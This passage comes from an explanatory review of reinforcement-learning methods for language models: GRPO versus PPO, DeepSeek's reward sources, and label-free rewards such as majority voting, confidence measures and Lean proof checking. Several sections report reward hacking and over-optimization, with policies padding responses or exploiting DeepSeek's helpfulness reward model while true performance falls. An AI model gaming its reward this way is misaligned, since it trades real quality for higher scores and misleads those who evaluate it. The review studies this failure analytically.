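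This helps when the reward model badly overrates one response. Suppose the first summary is repetitive padding, but the reward model gives it 10 instead of 2.1. Under GRPO, the group's mean rises to about 2.9 and the second summary's advantage falls from 0.55 to −0.36, so the policy becomes less likely to write a good summary. Under GPRS, the second summary keeps its advantage of 0.125. The padding still ranks first under both methods, because GPRS can limit the damage from a bad score but doesn't detect the error.

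Zhu and colleagues tested GPRS on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. They used 20% of each dataset for training on examples, 40% for the reward model and the rest for reinforcement learning, with four responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy's responses with its responses from before reinforcement learning. The table gives average win rates, in percent, for Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B.

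| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| GPRS | 63.0 | 65.0 |

GRPO raised the reward model's scores substantially, partly by training the policy to write longer responses, which were often repetitive or uninformative. In one case, a user asked about the best time to visit Hawaii and the GRPO policy explained how shops process card payments. GRPO's win rate also changed considerably when Zhu and colleagues varied the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while GPRS's win rate was steadier. In mathematics, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, the two methods performed almost equally, with average accuracies of 47.0% for GRPO and 47.4% for GPRS.

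Both methods subtract a group mean, so they differ in the numbers they average. The study did not test PPO or vary the number of labels. Being small and being trained on few labels are different weaknesses in a reward model, though a method that tolerates the first may also tolerate the second. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, each GPRS update should produce responses that beat the previous policy's at least half the time, as scored by the reward model. The proof does not show that people would agree with those scores.

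### What the critic contributes

Outside language models, removing the critic can hurt performance. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO with its critic clearly beat every method without one on all the tasks except pole balancing, which is short and simple. The group baseline did about as well as simpler averages. On HalfCheetah, a running task in which an attempt never ends early, none of the methods without a critic learned successfully until the researchers gave distant rewards less weight.

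The critic can predict a different reward at each moment, which helps identify which action made things better or worse. If a simulated runner takes 50 good steps and then stumbles, GRPO rewards or penalizes the good steps and the stumble together, because they share one advantage.

De Oliveira and colleagues explain why language models suffer less from this. A language model already writes competently before reinforcement learning, each response has a clear end, and the reward usually comes only at that end. Their tests also put GRPO at a disadvantage because the groups mixed attempts from different starting positions, which is probably why small groups worked better than large ones.

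Slower learning without a critic would cost extra labels only if people scored every attempt.

### Indirect savings and over-optimization

Scoring new responses with a reward model saves labels for PPO just as much as for GRPO. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes PPO training with 1.25 million prompts and reference responses, a dataset built without human annotators.

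Dropping the critic also frees memory. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO uses only two of PPO's four models when rewards are rule-based, because it then needs no reward model either.

A developer could use the freed memory for a larger reward model or for more responses per prompt, hoping to need fewer labels. Hou and colleagues tried both changes with PPO. The larger reward model helped with reasoning, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, their test of general preferences. They suggest that the larger model had learned the noise in its training data. Most of the benefit from extra responses came from increasing the number per prompt from one to four, and with 16 the AlignBench score fell markedly.

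Extra optimization can therefore make a policy worse by human standards. *Over-optimization* occurs when a policy's score from a fixed reward model keeps rising after its responses stop improving or while they get worse. When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose throughout, but performance in mathematics and programming soon leveled off.

A reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes one remedy, online RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect human preferences on the policy's latest responses and update the reward model. The reward model can then score new responses without more human labels only until it needs another update.

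GRPO might need fresh labels sooner than PPO. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, GRPO moved the model further from its starting point and lengthened its responses more. The baseline may not be the cause, because DeepSeek's supplement suggests that the way PPO applies the penalty for moving away from the reference model may discourage long responses. Neither team measured how soon each algorithm would need fresh labels.

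### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would plot the quality of the trained policy against the number of human labels, once for each baseline:

1. Train a series of reward models on increasing numbers of labels, such as 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 pairs.
2. With each reward model, train one policy using a critic and another using a group baseline. Keep the starting model, prompts, number of responses, reward scaling and penalty the same, and tune both methods equally carefully.
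3. Have people compare the policies' responses with those of a fixed reference model.
4. Repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

If the group baseline reached a 60% win rate with 20,000 labels and the critic needed 40,000, it would have halved the number of labels needed for that win rate. If the curves coincided, the group baseline would have saved none. A second version of the experiment could include the effects of over-optimization by collecting fresh labels during training.

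Three searches of arXiv found no study that tests this, although a wider search might. The closest is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which plots win rates against the number of preference choices for four ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000.

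The baseline cannot explain this tenfold saving, because none of the four methods had a critic and all updated the policy in a similar way, using the predicted probability that one response would beat another, minus one half. The best method needed fewer labels because it chose informative comparisons and continuously updated the reward model with people's choices between the policy's latest responses. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and one hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each possible pair would win. The system then asked people about the pair on which those predictions varied most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, for example, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" was much more informative than one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

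A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices in this experiment and also judged the final policies. Asghari and colleagues project that the saving would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

Other researchers have also saved labels by choosing examples carefully. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on labeled pairs, with no critic or group baseline. Training on a selected 10% of the prompts in a preference dataset scored slightly higher on the Arena-Hard benchmark (30.3) than training on all of them (at most 29.1). *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used GRPO throughout, varied which examples to annotate on a limited budget, and found that selecting them by difficulty could make learning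 substantially more efficient.

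## What replaced human preference labels in DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek replaced human preference labels with answer checks for mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, and with another language model's judgments for helpfulness. It has not disclosed who labeled its safety data. The three DeepSeek models that made GRPO known, DeepSeekMath (2024), R1-Zero (2025) and R1 (2025), each got their rewards in a different way.

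### DeepSeekMath's reward model

DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model, as InstructGPT had, but the reward model's training data contained no human preferences. The data came from what Shao and colleagues call a "rule", which checks whether a response's answer is correct. The reward model learned from this data to score responses, and GRPO used those scores as rewards.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 18, and the policy's four solutions end in 18, 18, 20 and 12. The rule would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO would turn into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A reward model trained on many such rewards might instead give 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the advantages would then be about 1.40, 0.41, −0.58 and −1.24. These graded scores help if the second solution reached 18 through a lucky mistake of a kind the reward model has learned to recognize. But a reward model may also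 give a high score to a fluent wrong solution, while the rule would always give 0 to a solution ending in 20.

Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces all correct solutions equally and doesn't penalize wrong ones. GRPO did better, which they attribute to the way it varies the size of rewards and penalties. Because GRPO added both graded scores and penalties, the comparison doesn't show that the reward model was better than the rule used to train it.

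The iterative variant of GRPO retrains the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. After each round, the current policy also becomes the new reference model. The rule can grade the new solutions, so retraining requires computation but no human labels, unlike the updates in online RLHF. Shao and colleagues ran two rounds and got most of the improvement from the first.

People also contributed to DeepSeekMath through the dataset of worked solutions that the policy first learned to imitate, which supplied the questions for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, but it didn't increase the share of problems that the policy could solve at least once in many attempts. Shao and colleagues conclude that it made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental abilities.

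### R1-Zero's answer checks

R1-Zero had no learned reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's main paper on R1-Zero and R1, its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts:

- The *accuracy reward* depends on whether the response matches the reference answer or passes the test cases. In mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a program can find it.
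- The *format reward* depends on whether the policy has put its reasoning between designated tags.

Once every response in a group uses the tags, only accuracy affects the advantages.

DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. It did not give the cost of labels as a reason.

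Answer checks can still save a lot of labeling, because one reference answer can be used to score any number of responses, while a preference label covers only one pair. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. A reference answer also stays valid however much the policy changes.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Human competitors averaged 37.8%.

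### Who produced the answers and tests

People outside DeepSeek did much of the human work behind these rewards. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the mathematics problems as exam and competition questions, up to the level of international Olympiads. The people who set such questions normally write the answers too. Some of the programming tasks came from real bug reports on GitHub, each with unit tests that the faulty code failed.

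Programs and models produced some of the material. The logic data, for example, included synthetic puzzles with answers that a program could check. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their test cases. It created replacements as follows:

1. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate test cases.
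2. DeepSeek ran correct submissions on these cases and discarded the cases on which they produced incorrect outputs.
3. From the remaining cases, it selected those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

The model could therefore write the tests, but DeepSeek needed submissions already known to be right or wrong to identify the good tests. The supplement describes this procedure in its account of the examples that R1 imitated before reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek may not have used it for every programming problem in the reward data.

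The need to check answers also limited which problems R1-Zero could learn from. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify, and it used multiple-choice questions for science. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing or through bad reasoning, and it then receives the same accuracy reward as for any other correct response.

R1-Zero also depended on human writing used in pretraining. Its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web. DeepSeek credits this material with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so humans did not write all of the material.

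### The return of preference data in R1

R1-Zero's responses were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general question answering, because it had trained only on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek trained R1 to correct these faults, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3-Base imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks used rewards computed by rules.
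3. The model from stage 2 generated solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3-Base then imitated about 600,000 of these examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests, and used learned reward models for the general ones.

The supplement gives the following numbers of prompts for reinforcement learning.

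| Type | Prompts | Expected output | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Program | Test cases |
| STEM | 22,000 | Multiple-choice option | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Option or number | Automatic check |
| General | 66,000 | Ranked responses | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |

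General prompts make up 45% of this total. The accompanying text adds 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 harmlessness prompts. If these are included, general and harmlessness prompts together make up 47%. Almost half of R1's prompts therefore had no answer to check against.

DeepSeek also turned one human preference into a rule. To discourage the model from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This required no preference labels because the developers already knew what they wanted and could measure it by counting words. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced programming performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable output.

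### Who ranked the responses

The supplement attributes the general rewards to two reward models, each trained on "ranked responses", which sounds like the work of human labelers. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the helpfulness pairs. For each pair, the process was as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 received a user's request and two candidate responses. Its instructions were to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether the responses were helpful, relevant and concise and, where appropriate, creative.
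2. It chose one of five verdicts, from "Assistant A is significantly better" through a tie to "Assistant B is significantly better".
3. DeepSeek repeated the judgment four times, randomly deciding which response appeared as A, and averaged the scores.
4. It kept the pair only if the average difference was greater than 1.

The paper does not give the numerical scale. Suppose "significantly better" counts as 2, "slightly better" as 1 and a tie as 0. A response with verdicts of 2, 1, 2 and 1 in its favor would average 1.5, and DeepSeek would keep the pair. Four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would drop the pair. If DeepSeek-V3 favored whichever response came first, its verdicts would tend to cancel out because the order was random.

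This left 66,000 pairs, about as many as the human comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long answers.

Averaging four of DeepSeek-V3's judgments makes the labels more consistent, but it can't remove a bias that appears in all of them. Such a bias may also affect R1's evaluation. The judging prompt used the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4-Turbo, on which R1 scored 92.3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5. A policy trained to score well with one language model under these instructions may score well with another for the same reasons, so the result is weak evidence of what people prefer. DeepSeek also reports R1's ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses, so it still relied on human preferences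 to evaluate the finished model.

The source of the safety labels is less clear. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. The paper does not specify whether people, a language model or both applied the labels. Even if people applied them, these were not preference labels in the sense used here, because each label applied to a single response. The reward model learned to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, so the supplement's phrase "ranked responses" doesn't fit the safety data well.

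### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

Human preferences may also have reached R1 indirectly through DeepSeek-V3, which had gone through supervised training and reinforcement learning before DeepSeek used it as a judge. If that training used human preference labels, R1's helpfulness reward partly reflected the judgments of the people who labeled data for V3. The R1 papers don't settle this. In an online description of its training methods, DeepSeek says only that it constructs or annotates question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically".

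Some of the published figures are also unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* says the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs, while the supplement lists 66,000 general prompts for reinforcement learning. The two sets may share the same prompts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through its data, which implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning prompts in the supplement.

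Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures about its models. The report gives no points on where DeepSeek gets new human-generated data, what instructions the workers receive, or how they are paid and protected, but it does give points for describing synthetic data. A published critique of the R1 study, introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also objects to the study's opaque disclosure of its training data. Outsiders therefore can't verify that DeepSeek used few human labels, though a low disclosure score doesn't show that it used many.

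### What the human annotators did

DeepSeek describes some human work, mostly on the examples that R1 was trained to imitate. For the first stage of training, it collected thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used their versions as examples for rewriting more data, and people checked all the results.

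DeepSeek says it gave R1 a first-person reasoning style mainly for the product, because users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles a person's own thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the style reflects its engineering choices, not human-like intelligence.

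These annotators therefore expressed a style preference without marking which of two responses was better. A few rewritten examples could influence thousands of others through the language model, so this method also required less human writing.

People also contributed to the third stage. For some general tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek also reused part of DeepSeek-V3's earlier training data. For some reasoning problems that the rules couldn't handle, DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's answer instead, but it still needed a reference answer for comparison.

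Scientific American reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 is the price of renting the graphics processors at $2 an hour. It excludes annotators' wages, so it can't show how much DeepSeek saved on human labor.

### Reward hacking and the last 400 steps

The helpfulness reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking, which DeepSeek had tried to avoid in R1-Zero. The supplement charts a training run of about 700 steps in which the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model.

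The decline was visible because programming performance can be tested independently of the reward model. The chart does not show whether the responses also became less helpful to people. To find that out, DeepSeek would have needed human judgments or another evaluator that didn't share the reward model's errors.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. The earlier round of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

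The preference rewards therefore applied during less than a quarter of the final stage, even though general prompts make up nearly half of the list. DeepSeek limited them because it could trust the reward model's scores only for a short time; the cost of labels had little to do with it. Human labels might have produced a better reward model, but policies can exploit such a model too, and the group baseline does not prevent this.

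### Where the savings came from

The answer checks saved the most human labor in reasoning, but only some of that labor would have been preference labeling. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with one preference reward model for all kinds of requests. Without the checks, DeepSeek would have needed preference labels for mathematics and code if it had done the same. But DeepSeekMath had already avoided them by training its reward model on answers marked by a rule. Unlike DeepSeekMath, R1-Zero also did without the reward model and the worked solutions that the policy would have imitated first. *DeepSeek-R1* accordingly claims to remove the need for "human-labeled reasoning trajectories", which are example responses, not preference labels.

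AI judging gave the clearest saving in preference labels. DeepSeek-V3 judged 66,000 pairs that people would otherwise have had to compare. Matching its four judgments per pair would have taken 264,000 human judgments, plus those for the pairs that DeepSeek discarded. DeepSeek trained a reward model on these pairs but used it for only 400 steps. The safety labels can't be counted as a saving because people may have made them.

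None of these savings can be traced to the group baseline. DeepSeek could have used the same reference answers, test cases and judgments from DeepSeek-V3 with PPO, and in its own comparison on MATH, a well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO. The baseline may have helped indirectly, by reducing the computation needed to train a model as large as R1-Zero on answer checks. The model has 671 billion parameters and took about 198 hours to train on 512 GPUs, and training a critic as well would have required considerably more computation. This possible benefit supports the weak form of the claim, but DeepSeek's results don't show whether it would have gone back to human preference labels without GRPO.

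## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace labels?

Agreement among a model's own answers can replace reference answers in mathematics, at least for short training runs and for models that already get many of the questions right. There is little evidence that it can replace human preference labels, because nearly all the experiments use problems with one correct answer, and training on these didn't need preference labels.

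In these methods, a vote or a measure of confidence turns the answers into rewards before GRPO compares them.

### A majority vote as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which trains a policy on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one, which becomes the *pseudo-label*.
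3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 responses.

Suppose a policy answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. The pseudo-label is 12, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each answer of 12 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each answer of 15 gets −1.29. A reference answer would give the same advantages if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct it would give −0.77 and +1.29. In that case the vote reverses both signs, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

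The error can then reinforce itself. If the next eight answers include seven 12s and one 15, each 12 gets an advantage of +0.38 and the 15, the only correct answer, gets −2.65. If all eight answers are 12, every advantage is zero and the vote can no longer correct the mistake. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern for any group size and argues that it makes the policy lose the variety in its answers that it would need to discover a better one.

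The vote doesn't depend on GRPO's baseline. Zuo and colleagues also ran their method with PPO, which uses a critic, and PPO's accuracy on MATH-500 (a set of 500 MATH problems) stayed close to GRPO's throughout training.

### What the vote achieved

The following table shows some of Zuo and colleagues' results, as percentages of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

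| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much on MATH-500 when trained with pseudo-labels as when trained on the same questions with the true answers. Both runs trained on the test questions, so the scores don't measure how well the policy handles new problems. However, policies trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

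The trained policies outperformed the votes they started from. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority answers. This is possible because training repeats the votes. An update on one question can improve the policy's answers to another, and the next vote on the second question may then be correct.

Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why the method works on AIME, where only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong pseudo-label and rightly received 0. But rewards can be this accurate without being very useful for training. The policy started with an accuracy of about 13%, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the policy nothing.

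The few incorrect rewards can also determine the direction of the update. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, two of them are 9, and the other six are all different. The vote selects 9, and six of the eight rewards are correct. But the two responses with that answer get advantages of +1.73, so the policy learns to repeat a wrong answer. With a reference answer, all the rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

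Gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that mathematical ability was not the only obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

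At the other extreme, *SelectTTRL* (2026) notes that problems the model already solves reliably may bring only marginal gains for the compute spent on sampling and training. The vote is most useful on questions where the model's most common answer is correct but it often gives other answers.

### Confidence as the reward

A reward can also come from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own tokens, without comparing final answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses a measure called *self-certainty*. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give it as

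$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's prediction of the next token is from that uniform distribution. A related method, RENT, rewards low *entropy*, meaning low uncertainty about the next token:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

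A policy that gives each token in a two-token vocabulary a probability of 0.5 has a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and entropy falls to 0.33. A reward for high self-certainty and a reward for low entropy would both increase, whether or not the more likely token is right.

Chen and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems to compare these rewards with true answers. The table gives the models' accuracy on MATH-500, in percent.

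| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| True answers | 68.4 | 47.5 | 75.1 |
| Majority vote | 59.6 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Self-certainty | 57.1 | 42.4 | 72.5 |
| Low entropy | 65.0 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, each of the three label-free rewards produced more than 80% of the gain from true answers. For Llama, true answers added only about three points, and both confidence rewards made the model worse. Chen and colleagues ran these baselines for comparison with their own method and used the same training settings for all of them, so tuning each one separately might have improved the results.

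### Why longer training fails

A policy can increase its agreement or confidence without becoming more accurate. He et al. tested how long the benefits of rewarding agreement or confidence last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five such rewards, each tuned separately. At first, training with the majority vote matched or beat training with true answers. As training continued, the policy's answers agreed more and more with the vote while its accuracy on other tests fell. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

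The rewards failed in different ways:

- *Majority vote and self-certainty* deteriorated most slowly.
- *The probability of the whole response* favored very short answers, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003.
- *Low entropy* led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the policy can predict it almost perfectly, so repeating it again lowers the average entropy.

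He and colleagues explain the common pattern as *sharpening*, in which training makes the answers that the policy already prefers more likely. For the majority vote, let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. Maximizing the reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy would change this probability to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

If the policy outputs 12 with probability 0.625 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability rises to 0.82, and after two more rounds it reaches 0.97. A real update moves the probability only part of the way to these values. The formula doesn't depend on whether 12 is correct, so the probability rises just as much when 12 is wrong.

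The proof that this process ends in complete certainty assumes that the majority answer never changes. This was usually true when He and colleagues trained the model on single problems with an entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. But training on one problem could correct the answer to another, which is how a policy can outperform its initial votes.

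The amount of training data also affected stability. The policy remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. They recommend such rewards for training on small test sets, as Zuo et al. did, but do not expect them to work for large-scale training. Small sets are also risky because the policy's behavior then depends strongly on what the test data contain, as *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

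How soon a policy collapses depends on the starting model. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of similar size, already trained on R1's solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The label-free method therefore worked best on a model that had already learned from answers checked by other means. Most of these experiments used small models, so larger ones may take longer to collapse, but He and colleagues found no setting that prevented collapse.

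Later variants of the vote try to filter out unreliable pseudo-labels. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of these variants still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the pseudo-labels are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always incorrect and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, but the policy still did better on two mathematics competitions than before training. The policy can't have learned the correct answers to those problems from the reward.

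*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported a more general version of this effect. According to a summary in Gorbett and Shirazi's *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially when the rewards were random, wrong or based only on format, but Llama and OLMo models did not. A likely reason is that training brought out abilities the Qwen models had already acquired in pretraining.

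Like a baseline, a random reward doesn't depend on the response, so it adds nothing to the policy gradient on average. Any consistent improvement must come from another part of the training procedure, possibly clipping.

These results weaken many claims of label-free gains, because an improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that the vote or the confidence measure provided useful information. A convincing experiment would also train the same model with random rewards and repeat the comparison on other model families. Zuo and colleagues report no run with random rewards, and their largest gains on AIME came from Qwen models. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better evidence, because that model gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 and random rewards reportedly don't help Llama models.

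Matching the results of training on true answers doesn't settle whether agreement can replace labels either. If a Qwen model improves mainly because training brings out abilities it already has, pseudo-labels could produce similar gains even when many of them are wrong.

### Checking the vote with a formal proof

Chen and colleagues designed JURY-RL to keep the vote from rewarding wrong answers. The vote only proposes an answer, and the proof checker Lean decides whether to reward it:

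1. The policy writes eight responses, and the most common answer becomes the proposal.
2. A language model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement, and another model checks that the translation is faithful.
3. A third model tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, responses with the proposed answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
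4. If no proof succeeds, a fallback called ResZero assigns the rewards.

The fallback is necessary because a failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong. ResZero slightly penalizes the majority and favors the more common answers among the rest. If $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the group and $c$ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments), the rewards are

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer}\end{cases}$$

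Here $z_i$ is the fraction of the other minority responses that give the same answer as response $i$, and $\bar z$ is the average of these fractions.

In the earlier example, suppose Lean can't confirm 12. The three responses that say 15 all agree, so $z_i-\bar z$ is zero. They get rewards of about 0.004, and the five that say 12 get about −0.002. GRPO divides these small rewards by their equally small standard deviation, so the advantages become +1.29 for 15 and −0.77 for 12, the same as if Lean had proved that 15 was correct. If 12 was right and the prover failed to find a proof, the update trains the policy towards the wrong answer. The penalty on 12 is much weaker when the minority is divided. If two of the three responses say 15 and the other says 20, the advantages are +1.20 for 15, −2.26 for 20 and only −0.03 for 12.

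Lean checks proofs reliably, but the translation into formal statements introduces errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the system accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model used as a judge was less strict: 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.1% of the correct answers. When training of Qwen2.5-7B began, the majority answer was correct for about 51% of problems, and the system accepted the majority answer for 53%. These figures imply that the system rewarded a wrong answer in about 8% of groups and failed to confirm a right one in about 6%.

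Across nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge, JURY-RL's average scores were close to those from training with true answers:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, with ResZero as fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, with no reward as fallback | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
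| Proof, with majority vote as fallback | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

The last row casts some doubt on the comparison. By the published formulas, this method gives responses with the majority answer a reward of 1 whether or not Lean accepts that answer, which makes it the same as ordinary majority voting. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 7.2 points lower. Either the implementation differed in some undescribed way, or results vary greatly between training runs. If they do vary that much, JURY-RL's 2.5-point lead over majority voting on that model could be partly chance.

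Checking proofs also slows training. A training step with true answers took about 100 seconds, and verification initially added about 200 more, although storing earlier results reduced the added time later in training. The method could be worthwhile for new problems without known answers, but the MATH problems in the experiment already had them. It would not work for comparing summaries of Reddit posts, because nobody can formally prove that one summary is better than another.

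### Rewards for tasks without a checkable answer

Voting is hard to apply to open-ended writing because two good summaries rarely use the same words. A program could group responses by meaning, as the EMPO method does, and reward those in large groups. But the most common response isn't necessarily the one people prefer. If three summaries of the first-date post mention only the beach and a fourth also mentions that the poster is nervous, a vote would favor the first three, while the person in the earlier example preferred the summary that included his nervousness.

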